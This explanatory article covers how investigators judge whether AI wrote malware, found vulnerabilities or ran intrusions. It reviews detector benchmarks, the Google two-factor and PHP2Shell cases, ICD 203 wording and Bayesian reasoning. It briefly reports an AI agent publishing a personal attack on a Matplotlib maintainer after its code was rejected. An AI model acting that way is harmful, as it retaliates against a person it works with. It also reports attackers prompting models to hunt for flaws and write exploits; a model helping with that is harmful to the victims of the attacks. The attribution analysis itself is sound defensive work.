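The largest test suggests that detectors rarely keep their high scores on unfamiliar kinds of code. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) contains two million samples of code in nine languages, including machine-written code from 77 models. It scores detectors by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses machine-written code or labels human code as machine-written. Detectors averaged 0.63 on the languages and kinds of code they had trained on, and 0.42 in unfamiliar programming languages. Detectors trained on solutions to programming puzzles averaged 0.20 on research code and general software, even in familiar languages. On the test as a whole, random guessing scored 0.46, higher than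 every detector the researchers had trained for it. Malware is also very different from puzzle solutions, so an investigator should expect scores closer to the low ones.

Detectors may have less trouble with code from a new language model than with a new kind of code. Orel and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark on which some detectors still scored above 0.80 on code from models they had not seen. Studies report that detectors do worse on unfamiliar programming languages, but differ on which languages are hardest. *MultiAIGCD* (2025) reports a particularly large drop for Go, while *CoDet-M4* (2025) reports that Go was comparatively easy and JavaScript the hardest.

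False accusations are a particular problem. Some human-written programs in *AICD Bench* fooled every detector, although the researchers could find nothing machine-like in them, while no AI-written program fooled them all. In a separate test with four possible answers, the best detector labelled 7% of human code as AI-written and another 15% as a mixture of human and AI work. It also labelled 58% of the real mixtures as fully AI-written, so if a hacker wrote a tool and had a model polish it, this detector would probably label the whole tool AI-written. Detection is harder still when someone has altered machine-written code to look human. *Droid* (2025), which *AICD Bench* builds on, found most existing detectors "almost entirely unusable" against such code.

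*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) reports a small test of GPTZero on 18 programming problems, each with one human solution and one from each of seven AI tools. Judging by its scores, GPTZero flagged 15 of the 18 human programs as AI-written, and 16 to 18 of the programs from each AI tool. A positive result from GPTZero was therefore almost worthless as evidence. Two detectors made for code, DetectCodeGPT and GPTSniffer, recognised none of the human programs as human-written.

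General-purpose models did better in some cases. GPT-5-mini was right 76% to 96% of the time, depending on which tool had written the code, while Claude Sonnet 5 was right 33% to 71% of the time. Djire then told both models to consider the code's vocabulary and apparent purpose before answering, much as a human analyst would. With those instructions, Claude became more accurate and GPT-5-mini less accurate on code from all seven tools. An AI tool's verdict, like Security Copilot's in the phishing case, therefore needs testing with the exact model and instructions the analyst used.

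Djire concludes that detectors become obsolete as models change. The experiment doesn't really show this, because the AI tools were about as old as the detectors. The tools included ChatGPT, which the detector GPTSniffer was designed to recognise.

### Detectors on malware

*MASCOT-Android* (Li et al., 2026) collected the source code of 1,093 malicious Android programs from 2011 to January 2025 and ran GPTZero and GPTSniffer on those written in Java. The number labelled AI-assisted began to rise between 2017 and 2018. The paper notes that the timing fits milestones such as OpenAI's 2018 release of GPT-1. But no language model of that time could have written a working phone program, so the early rise is better evidence of false alarms than of AI assistance. The paper acknowledges that the detectors misclassified some programs from before 2018.

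Li and colleagues also traced a location-tracking program that one developer created in 2019 and others extended in 2021 and 2024. GPTSniffer gave a 99.9% probability that AI had written one file in the 2024 version, while GPTZero classified the same file as mainly human-written, with 13 traces of AI. GPTSniffer's result is weak evidence because the tool flagged everything in Djire's test. Li and colleagues sensibly warn against concluding that AI assisted any single program.

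### Naming the model

Identifying which model wrote the code is harder, except under favourable conditions. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports up to 95.4% accuracy on C programs, but its classifier only had to choose from a fixed list of models. Rashidi's classifier chose among seven models and was right 48% of the time. Always guessing the most common model would have been right 17% of the time. The classifier tended to confuse models from the same family.

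Orel and colleagues had their detectors identify only the family of the model that wrote the code, not the specific model. The detectors averaged a macro-F1 of 0.15 on code from models included in their training data and 0.05 on code from other models in the same families. The best detector recognised 81% of the code from OpenAI's models, but the test included only two of these, and they were closely related. It labelled 48% of the code from StarCoder, an open-weight family, as human-written.

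A real attacker can choose from hundreds of models, including altered copies that no researcher has sampled. The decoys that Pasquini and colleagues built did better partly because they could get a visitor to write specific text on request, which an investigator with one leftover script can't do. IBM did not identify the model behind Slopoly. It suggested a less advanced one because the code was mediocre, but a strong model can also produce mediocre code if the request is careless.

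### When everyone's code is AI-written

These signs were more useful when few people wrote code with AI. Claude Code's development lead has said that "100% of my contributions to Claude Code were written by Claude Code", according to *VibeGuard* (2026), a paper on the security of AI-written software. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI had written up to 30% of the company's code, according to a news report cited in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025).

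Suppose the freight company's server holds 2,000 of its own scripts, 1,200 written with AI and 800 by hand, and the attacker added three more. The best detector in Orel and colleagues' four-way test labelled 78% of AI-written code and 7% of human code as AI-written. At those rates, it would flag about 1,000 of the company's own scripts, so searching for AI-written files would be a very poor way to find the attacker's three.

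As AI coding spreads, any given file is more likely to have been written by AI, even before an analyst looks for signs. But finding that an attacker used AI also becomes less informative, because it does less to distinguish them from other programmers.

The attacker may also have copied the code. More than a quarter of the programs Li and colleagues studied came from modified copies of other people's projects, so AI-written passages can spread to attackers who have never used a model. SC Media reports that the script Darktrace analysed was hosted on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. We can't tell from signs of AI authorship in the script whether the attacker generated it or found it there. Models can also turn published technical reports into imitations of known malware, which can confuse attribution to a group. Flores, Huq and colleagues conclude in *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded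 Cybercrime?* that such copycats complicate attribution but don't defeat more sophisticated analysis.

### Edited and compiled code

Besides deleting or planting comments, an attacker can ask a model to omit them or to rewrite code that a person designed. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, Pordanesh and Tan (2026) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 disguise programmers' personal styles and found it challenging to keep the programs working. Newer models would probably break fewer programs.

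Compiling code removes many signs of AI authorship without any effort from the attacker. A compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, discards comments, formatting and often most names. Analysts can partly reverse the process, but Li and colleagues point out that the result lacks the original comments and variable names and can distort the program's logic. IBM expects AI authorship to be much harder to spot in compiled malware than in scripts such as Slopoly.

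A compiled program keeps the text it displays or sends, and some information about how the programmer built it. Bitdefender, a security company, found emojis inside the compiled malware of APT36, a group based in Pakistan. It also found project data that pointed to code editors with built-in AI. Cybersecurity Help's *AI Vibeware campaign linked to Pakistan-based APT36 targets Indian government* adds that one password-stealing program had a template placeholder where the address of the attackers' server should have been, so it could not send them anything. Bitdefender called the evidence of AI assistance "conclusive". The editor data alone would show only that the programmer had access to AI, but together with the emojis and an error that any human author should have noticed, it makes a strong case.

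A fast pace of development is weaker evidence of AI assistance, because a programmer can change a few lines and compile a new version in minutes. Palo Alto Networks found seven versions of the FunkSec ransomware from the first six days of January 2025 and thought this rate suggested AI assistance, but the versions shared most of their code.

### From the file to the attack

Several strong signs in a script often support the claim that AI wrote at least part of it. CANFAIL's comments are good evidence that a model wrote the filler, but they don't show that it also wrote the malicious code, since the attackers could have added the filler to a program they wrote themselves.

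Showing that AI helped carry out an attack requires evidence beyond signs that it helped write the malware. In the APT36 case, Bitdefender was certain that AI had helped write the malware and equally clear that people had done the hacking by hand. IBM recovered none of the commands that Slopoly received, so a person, a script or an agent could have sent them.

Some files with signs of AI never reach a victim. Palo Alto Networks collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, including a few that merely had "ChatGPT" in the file name, and found only 12 of them in records from its customers' computers up to June 2025. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests, or ordinary malware posing as an AI product.

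## Whether AI found the vulnerability

Of the four claims, "AI found the flaw" is the hardest to establish, because the search happens on the attacker's machines, sometimes months before the attack. Evidence that a model wrote the script is not enough, since a person may have found the flaw it exploits. The freight company's logs might contain an odd request to the file-transfer server, but they wouldn't show how the sender knew it would work. The attacker may have spent weeks reading the server's source code, asked a model to read it, or bought the exploit, which works the same way in each case. If the attacker bought it, even a full copy of the attacker's computer may not help, because the evidence of how the flaw was found is on the seller's computer.

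### Google's two-factor case

The best-known claim that attackers found a flaw with AI came from Google Threat Intelligence Group in May 2026. Prominent cybercriminals had planned a mass break-in together, and Google analysed their exploits. One was a Python script that used a zero-day in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. The script let an attacker who already had a valid password skip two-factor authentication, the extra login step that often requires a code from the user's phone. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began. The criminals' own errors probably also hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

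Google had "high confidence" that the criminals used a model "to support the discovery and weaponization of this vulnerability", which covers both finding the flaw and writing the exploit. Google's shorter announcement, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, says only that Google believes the exploit "was developed with AI", which leaves open who found the flaw. OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt*, an AI-generated database entry, goes further and describes an attempt to use AI to "autonomously discover" the flaw, although Google never mentioned autonomy.

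Google published two kinds of evidence, the style of the script and the type of flaw.

### The style of the script

The script had many explanatory comments, detailed help menus and textbook formatting. It also included a CVSS score (a standard severity rating from 0 to 10) for the flaw, which Google called hallucinated. There was presumably no official score to copy, since the tool's maker didn't yet know about the flaw. A person could have worked one out with a public calculator, but an attacker has little reason to. Together, these signs are good evidence that a model wrote at least part of the script.

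The comments and invented score are very weak evidence of who found the flaw. A model needs a description of a flaw to write an exploit for it, but the attacker could have supplied one in two sentences, and the model might then have written the same comments and score.

The exploit's style is still indirect evidence that AI found the vulnerability. Someone who had a model write the exploit had access to a model and was willing to use it for crime, so they are more likely than the average attacker to have also used one in the search. But writing a short script from a description is much easier than finding an unknown flaw in a large program, and many people would use a model only for the script.

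### The type of flaw

The flaw was a mistaken assumption about trust. Google did not publish the details, so this example is invented. The freight company's server requires a code from the user's phone unless the login request is labelled as coming from the company's own app. The developer assumed that only the app would send that label. An attacker with a stolen password adds the label to an ordinary request and logs in without the code.

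Conventional tools tend to miss this kind of mistake. A fuzzer feeds a program many strange inputs and waits for a crash, but this mistake doesn't cause one. Static analysis tools search source code for known dangerous patterns, such as user input that reaches a database command unchecked, but the code may not contain any. Every line does what the developer intended. Google argues that a language model can work out what the login rule is for and notice that the exception defeats it. Google also concedes that models still struggle with the complicated access rules of large business systems.

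A person could also have found the vulnerability by reading the code, which was available to anyone because the criminals' target was open-source. In 2018, before language models could do this kind of work, Peter Winter-Smith of the security company NCC Group found another flaw caused by a mistaken assumption about trust. Servers using libssh, a library for remote logins, would admit anyone who sent them the message that a login had succeeded.

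A fuzzer or scanner is therefore unlikely to have found this flaw, but the flaw's type is much weaker evidence of whether a model or a human reviewer did. Suppose criminals find 100 zero-days, 30 with a model's help and 70 without, and logic errors like this one make up 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. That gives 18 logic errors found with a model and 21 found without. Learning that a flaw is a logic error would then raise the probability that a model helped find it from 30% to 46%. These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because criminals don't publish how they find vulnerabilities.

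Investigators can test whether AI could have found the flaw by giving the unfixed code to the models available at the time, without hints or internet access, and running each model many times. If the models reported the flaw in most runs, an attacker who asked one would probably have found it. If they missed it in hundreds of runs, the claim that AI found it would be doubtful. Google published no such test. Even if every run found the flaw, investigators would still need evidence that the criminals asked a model to look for it.

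### What would justify high confidence

The published evidence justifies high confidence that a model helped write the exploit, but not that one helped find the flaw. Google's wording makes its claim easier to defend, since a model could "support" the discovery by explaining one function to a person who then spotted the mistake. Google may also have unpublished evidence, such as the criminals' messages or files, since it knew about their plan and had their exploits.

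The best evidence would be a log of the discovery, in which a model reads the code, points out the exception and writes a test that succeeds. The log would have to concern the flaw the exploit uses, since models sometimes find a different one. The attacker's prompts would also matter. "Find a way past the login" leaves the search to the model. If the attacker instead asked "Can I skip the code by adding this label?", they already had the idea. If the model listed 40 suspected flaws and a person worked out which one was real, both contributed to the discovery.

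Dates help as well, especially in a provider's records, which the attacker can't alter. If an attacker makes an open-ended request in March, the model's answer identifies the flaw, and an exploit first appears in April, that is strong evidence that the model found the flaw. If the earliest prompt already describes the flaw, the model probably helped with the exploit rather than finding the flaw. If the first prompt came after the fix was public, the attacker may have learned about the flaw from the fix.

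Google's report has two examples of such prompts. UNC2814, a spying group, told Gemini to act as a security expert and look for flaws in router software that would let an outsider take control without logging in. This prompt shows that the group used AI to search for flaws, but only an answer that named a real flaw would show that AI found one. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse catalogued flaws and check exploits for them. Other people had already found those flaws, so the prompts are evidence that AI helped with tools.

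A defender's AI may also find the same flaw independently. Google says its flaw-hunting agent Big Sleep helped find a vulnerability that attackers were about to use. Like a laboratory test, this shows that an AI could find the flaw. It doesn't show how the attackers found it, and Google doesn't claim that they used AI.

### The PHP flaws

Defenders want credit for what they find and have to convince the software's maker that it is real, so they leave much better records of their discoveries. The two PHP flaws known as PHP2Shell are a good example. Roughly 70% of websites run PHP, and both flaws could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) traces the discovery to Patch the Planet, a programme through which OpenAI gave open-source projects access to its restricted security models. Researchers at the security company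 Calif reported both flaws to the PHP Foundation on 11 August 2026. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them.

*AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) and *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) credited the discovery to AI. But according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), one of the flaws had already come up in an outside security audit in 2024. Work on it stalled because PHP's developers disagreed about how to fix it without breaking other software and knew of no way to use it to run code. *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (Tom's Hardware) reports that researchers working with AI then turned that flaw into working exploits in two weeks.

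It is more accurate to say that AI helped show how dangerous that known bug was than to say that AI found it. The difference matters in an investigation because "finding a vulnerability" can mean noticing a mistake, realising that an attacker could use it, or proving that with an exploit. Calif also credited another researcher with the initial discovery and an exploit, so headlines can leave out a person's part even when the finders acknowledge it. OpenAI, whose models were involved, benefits when AI gets the credit.

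It is much less clear how the attackers learned of the flaws. EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP on 17 October, four days before the fixes, but could not tell whether it would have worked. Rumours about the flaws began to spread on social media only about two days later. Someone may have found a flaw independently, with or without AI. But several companies already knew about the flaws, so details could have leaked, and the attempt could also have been a researcher's test. The record of the attempt is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

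### From patch to exploit

Anyone who compares the versions of a program before and after a fix can learn a lot about the flaw, and exploit_agent was built to do this. The date of the first attack is therefore some evidence of where the attacker's knowledge came from.

| First known use of the exploit | Likely source of the attacker's knowledge |
|---|---|
| Before anyone reported the flaw to the software's maker | The attacker's own search, or a seller |
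| After the report but before the fix | The same, or a leak |
| Hours or days after the fix | The fix itself, or public descriptions of the flaw |
| Weeks or months after the fix | Somebody else's published exploit |

None of the rows reliably distinguishes a model from a person, and neither does speed. In October 2014, attackers began breaking into websites that used Drupal, a publishing system, within hours of a security fix, without help from language models. A person could hardly produce working exploits for 20 different products, each within hours of its fix, so a record like that would be good evidence of an automated system such as exploit_agent. But each fix would have shown where to look for the vulnerability, so the record would mostly support the claim that AI wrote the tools.

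The hundreds of mostly broken, probably AI-written exploits that Otto describes, which followed the PHP fixes of 21 October, fit this pattern. The people who produced them had plenty to work from. Calif had accidentally published a video of its exploit, and copies circulated after it deleted the original. The software company Chainguard released files containing the fix before the official announcement, and the PHP Foundation said this let attackers study it early. The exploits are evidence that many people asked a model for one, but they have no bearing on who found the flaws. They also don't measure the harm. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, writes that a wave of mass hacks was largely averted.

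A flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software shows another way to get this wrong. An AI research agent from Hacktron, working for defenders, found it without human help. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploit the flaw within four days of its publication and five more groups within a week. The attackers may have used no AI at all, even though the headline "Hackers exploit flaw found by AI" would be true. The AI's discovery was not part of their attack, so the first claim does not apply.

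Public records can't yet show how common such cases are. The CVE catalogue, the main public list of known flaws, has no standard label for AI discoveries, and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without adding them to it. Google therefore had to estimate which flaws AI had probably found. Half of those could let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google thinks the difference is largely due to researchers pointing their agents at critical systems, and criminals may choose different targets, so severity isn't a reliable sign that AI found a flaw.

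### Counting zero-days

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026, counts 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, against an average of eight a month in 2025. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the average for 2026 as 11 a month. If that average includes August, the other seven months averaged between nine and ten, only slightly more than in 2025.

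August's high count was probably not just chance. If zero-days appeared independently at a steady rate of eight a month, the chance that any of the 20 months would reach 22 would be about one in 1,500. But zero-days come in clusters, because one group may use several in a campaign and one investigation may uncover a batch, so a month like August is less surprising than the calculation suggests.

Even if the rise is real, we can't tell from the count how attackers found the flaws. They may have used AI, but there may also have been more attackers, or defenders may have become better at noticing attacks. Attackers may also have been saving up secret flaws and rushed to use them because they expected defenders' AI to find them soon. In that case, AI would have caused the increase without helping attackers find any flaws. A flat count wouldn't rule out attackers using AI to find flaws either,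 since defenders' AI also removes flaws that attackers could have used.

Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as a zero-day only if attackers exploited it before a fix was public. It can count only exploitation it knows about, so it revises its totals when past incidents come to light. If Google stopped the two-factor attack before anyone exploited the flaw, the best-known zero-day attributed to AI doesn't meet Google's definition.

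Most of the growth was in attacks on flaws that already had a fix. Exploited flaws of all kinds rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026. Excluding zero-days, the average rose from about 2.5 to seven, so flaws with a fix account for roughly 60% of the increase. Google thought it "possible" that attackers were using AI to study fixes and published exploits. The headline of Greig (2026), *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, leaves out that caution, though the article quotes Google's wording.

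A breakdown of the August zero-days would be more useful than the total. If most of the increase came from logic errors in open-source programs, while the number of memory errors and other crash-causing flaws stayed the same, AI would become a better explanation. But a new team of skilled human code reviewers could produce the same pattern, so investigators would still need logs or prompts from the individual cases.

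## From evidence to a stated level of confidence

Investigators rarely get the one log that would settle the question. They are more likely to have a fast intrusion, a tidy script and a model provider that found nothing in its records, and they still have to tell somebody whether it was AI. AI Investigations' *Start here*, a guide for people who investigate incidents involving AI, notes that the field has no established methodology and no shared standard of evidence. But intelligence analysts and forensic scientists have worked on parts of the problem, and their methods fit together into seven steps:

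1. Name the claim. "AI was involved" is too vague to test, but "an agent issued the commands between 02:00 and 02:40" is either true or false.
2. List the rival explanations, such as a team of people, a script, or one person pasting code from a chatbot.
3. Set a base rate, which is the share of comparable incidents in which the claim is true, before considering this incident's evidence.
4. Weigh each piece of evidence by asking how many times more probable it is if the claim is true than if it is false.
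5. Check for dependence, since two pieces of evidence may partly be the same one counted twice.
6. Choose the words, and state the probability separately from the quality of the evidence.
7. Say what would change the judgement.

*Attribution Methodology*, an online guide to identifying attackers, recommends much the same steps but leaves out the base rate. Companies that attribute attacks to AI rarely state a base rate either, although it can matter as much as the evidence.

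The procedure can also end in "we don't know". In February 2026 an agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of the charting software Matplotlib after the project rejected its code. AI Investigations lists the attribution as blocked, because nobody has reliably identified who deployed the agent and people still dispute how autonomously it acted.

### Probability and confidence in ICD 203

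The best-known rules for wording uncertain judgements are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, and it applies to all of them. ODNI set the standards in 2007 and most recently reapproved them in 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*. The directive gives analysts two sets of terms for probability and strongly encourages them not to mix the two.

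| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from probability. It describes the basis for the judgement, including how much source material the analysts have, how good it is and how well they understand the topic. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

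An analyst's level of confidence is separate from the probability being estimated, so "high confidence" does not correspond to a percentage. Suppose complete records show that an agent issued 300 of an attacker's 600 commands and a person issued the rest, but one command has lost its label. The probability that the agent issued that command is 50%, and an analyst can have high confidence in that figure.

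ODNI's *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017) contains a published example. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) all judged that the Russian government had wanted to help Donald Trump's chances of winning in 2016. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this judgement and the NSA had moderate confidence, so they rated the basis for the same conclusion differently. None of them gave a percentage. ODNI also describes attribution as a series of judgements, not a simple statement of who did it. That approach suits attribution to AI assistance well, because each of the four claims needs its own probability.

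A paper by the US National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, argues that ICD 203 never properly defined its confidence levels. All the agencies gave most weight to the quality of their sources, but only some also considered how many assumptions they had made or whether somebody might be deceiving them. Many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper also says that probability and confidence are "separate but not separable". It would make no sense to say with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, because near certainty needs good evidence. Likewise, an analyst who writes "An agent almost certainly ran the attack, but we have low confidence in this" should lower the probability.

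Security companies have borrowed the scale. In its *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, Sophos requires several sources of good, consistent information for high confidence, with few gaps, few assumptions and little potential for deception. It adds that a high-confidence judgement may still be wrong. Google Threat Intelligence Group gave no probability for its claim about the two-factor flaw. Its published evidence that AI helped find the flaw would probably not meet Sophos's standard for high confidence.

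### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a base rate with evidence. It is simplest with odds. A probability of 10% means one chance for and nine against, or odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change how likely the claim is, and evidence with a ratio below 1 makes it less likely.

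In the freight company's case, the claim could be that an agent ran the intrusion, meaning the agent, not a person or a script, chose and issued the commands. Whether a human supervised the agent is a separate question. All the figures in this example, including the 10% base rate, are invented.

| Evidence | Agent-run intrusions that show it | Other intrusions that show it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
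| Speed (2,400 commands in 40 minutes) | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Adaptive repair (corrections that fit each error) | 80% | 8% | 10 |
| Script style (comments that explain every step) | 80% | 40% | 2 |

The ratio for speed is low because scripts are fast too. The ratio for style is even lower because many attackers now use a model to write scripts, which they then run by hand.

Multiplying the three ratios gives 60, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 60:9. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, which is 60/69, or about 87%. ICD 203 calls this "very likely".

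With a base rate of 2%, the odds start at 1 to 49 and end at 60 to 49, a probability of 55%. The logs and the script are the same, but the conclusion is now only slightly more likely to be true than false.

The 87% covers agents with and without a human supervisor. If half of the agents that leave such traces work unsupervised, the probability that AI ran the intrusion without a human falls to about 43%. A company that announced an 87% chance of a fully autonomous attack would be overstating that chance, even though 87% is correct for agents in general.

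Missing evidence can also count against a claim, but only if we would expect to find that evidence if the claim were true. In the table, 20% of agent-run intrusions show no adaptive repair, compared with 92% of others. If the company's 120 failed commands had led to no corrections, the ratio for repair would have been about 0.2 instead of 10, and the final probability would have been 13%. By contrast, the lack of chatty comments in a compiled program means almost nothing, because compilers discard all comments.

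*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study of an AI agent's conduct in a security incident, applied the same rule. It used a language model to review the agent's commands and their results, but not the agent's own reasoning, and decide whether these favoured one explanation, the other or neither. The model was told to ignore how probable each explanation had been beforehand, and to treat something's absence as evidence only if one explanation clearly predicted it would be present. This is a good way to weigh evidence because it stops the reviewer's hunch about the answer from affecting how every item is judged.

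### Choosing a base rate

Forgetting the base rate is a common mistake called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that it limits intrusion detection software. Intrusions make up a tiny share of the activity such software monitors, so even with a low rate of false alarms, the false alarms can far outnumber the real ones. Axelsson (2000) illustrates the fallacy with a medical test that is right 99% of the time. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

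The base rate has to match the claim. If the claim is that an agent ran the intrusion, the starting point should be the share of attackers who let an agent run one, which is much lower than the share who use a chatbot for anything at all. Databases of AI attacks can't supply this figure by themselves because they leave out attacks without AI. Any figure from 2025 is probably too low by now, since agents have improved so much.

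An analyst can also easily count evidence twice at this stage. If the 10% came from a survey of unusually fast intrusions, it already reflects the speed, so the analyst has to leave out the ratio of 3. The same problem arises when a company calls in AI specialists because an attack looked like the work of an agent. A large share of the specialists' cases may well involve agents, but if they use that share as a base rate, they can't also count the features that prompted the call as evidence.

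If an analyst gives every explanation the same starting probability, that probability depends on how many explanations the analyst lists. With three (a person, a script and an agent), the agent would start at 33%, and the evidence in the example would raise that to 97%. If the analyst then split "a person" into "one person" and "a team", the agent would start at 25%, although nothing about the attack had changed. The starting figure can dominate the result in a single incident. It matters less in *ARCANE* (2026), a proposed system for recognising attackers across campaigns, which gives the known attackers equal probabilities at the start but updates them each time new evidence arrives.

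### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the claim is true, which is doubtful for speed and repair.

In the invented example, 900 of 1,000 agent-run intrusions are fast and 800 show adaptive repair. Of 1,000 other intrusions, 300 are fast and 80 show repair. If the two traits are unrelated within each group, we would expect 720 agent-run intrusions and 24 others to show both. Dividing 720 by 24 gives 30, which is the ratio for speed (3) multiplied by the ratio for repair (10).

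But perhaps most people who make such repairs are experienced attackers using a chatbot, and they also tend to be fast. If 60 of the 80 intrusions with repairs are also fast, the two signs together have a likelihood ratio of 720/60, or 12. Multiplying by the ratio of 2 for style gives 24. At a base rate of 10%, the probability is then 73% instead of 87%.

Dependence can also make evidence stronger. If people can make repairs only slowly, and scripts are fast but can't make repairs, very few intrusions without an agent will show both speed and repairs. With 12 such cases instead of 24, the joint ratio would be 60 and the probability 93%. Analysts should therefore treat "a fitting correction within seconds" as one piece of evidence with its own ratio, because they observed the two together.

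Overlap causes the largest errors in long lists of small signs. In the two-minute database theft, the way the commands were written provides five signs. Giving each a ratio of 2 would multiply the odds by 32, but a single ratio of 3 or 4 might be fair for all five together.

Script style also overlaps with repair, because a person who pastes in a chatbot's corrections will leave AI-written scripts behind. If nearly all attackers' scripts came to look AI-written, the ratio for style would fall to about 1. The probability, allowing for the overlap between speed and repair, would then be 57%.

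### Ratios that nobody has measured

Experiments provide a few real ratios. The best code detector in Orel and colleagues' four-way test had a ratio of about 11, GPTZero had at most 1.2 in Djire's small test, and falling for a decoy had about 2 in the study of decoy files. These figures apply to the code, models and decoys in those experiments, and an attacker's code and models may be quite different.

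There seem to be no comparable figures for speed and repair in real break-ins. To get them, researchers would need many intrusions whose history they already knew. They could have agents, human testers and scripts attack copies of the same network, then count how often each left a given trace. The figures would become outdated as agents changed.

Until then, most ratios are informed guesses, and the honest thing is to vary them and see what happens.

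| Base rate | Ratio for speed and repair together | Ratio for style | Probability | ICD 203 term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 2 | 87% | Very likely |
| 10% | 12 | 2 | 73% | Likely |
| 2% | 30 | 2 | 55% | Between roughly even chance and likely |
| 2% | 12 | 2 | 33% | Unlikely |

An analyst who finds all four rows reasonable should report a best estimate and a range of about 30% to 90%. This wide range shows the reader that the evidence so far is inconclusive. Leaving out the estimate and saying only "we cannot rule out AI" would be worse, because that is true of almost any intrusion. ICD 203 also says analysts should not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

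A wide range is also a good reason to look for one strong piece of evidence instead of adding several weak ones. Suppose the company obtains a provider's record of the same misspelt query, dated one second before the query arrived, and gives that match a ratio of 1,000. All four rows then end above 99%, so the company no longer needs to settle the base rate.

Forensic scientists often leave the base rate to the court. NIST quotes a European guideline under which the expert assesses the value of the findings and gives no opinion on the competing claims. The Netherlands Forensic Institute has worked with likelihood ratios since 2010, according to its *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015). The ratio can be a range, as in an example from the Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science's *Communicating uncertainty*, where some fibres provide 10 to 100 times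 more support for the idea that something happened in the living room than in the bedroom.

This would suit a security company that has only the attacker's script. It could report that the script's style is about twice as common when an agent ran the intrusion, and leave the rest of the assessment to someone who has the logs. But readers may mistake this ratio for the odds that an agent was responsible. Evidence that is 60 times more probable if an agent did it does not make an agent 60 times more probable than the alternatives. At a base rate of 2%, the odds in the example were only 60 to 49.

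A report that states confidence in words should always name the scale it uses, because the same word can mean different things on different scales. SWGDAM, a US working group on DNA analysis, recommends a verbal scale for likelihood ratios that runs from "limited" through "moderate" and "strong" to "very strong" support. US intelligence agencies also use "moderate" as a confidence level, but with a different meaning.

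People who estimate probabilities by instinct tend to be too certain. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed 63,130 estimates by 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time. Of the officials, 96% would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer. Two minutes of training brought a significant improvement.

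These were quick answers to survey questions, and Friedman cites a study of 1,514 real forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found the opposite bias. Subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would therefore be a mistake. But the officials were also especially prone to false positives, which is worrying when the question is "Did AI do this?" One precaution is to estimate each rival explanation separately. If an analyst gives an agent 80%, a team of people 30% and a script 20%, the total is 130% and at least one of the figures is too high.

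### What "confirmed" means

Some publications use grades instead of probabilities. *AI Hacking Incidents*, the online database, has three:

- **Confirmed:** the model provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI, and has evidence such as provider records, recovered prompts, a recording, forensic detail or malware that calls a model.
- **Strong:** a credible security company or agency infers the use of AI from artefacts, such as code or comments, without having observed it directly.
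- **Suspected:** the use of AI is plausible, but the evidence is thin or second-hand, comes from a single secondary source, or rests on the attacker's own claim.

The grades depend on who makes the claim and what kind of evidence they have, so they are closer to confidence levels than to probabilities. They are also broad. "Strong" would cover an inference from CANFAIL's comments, which label its filler as unused code, and could also cover a credible company's inference from tidy formatting. "Confirmed" doesn't require anyone outside the investigation to have checked the evidence.

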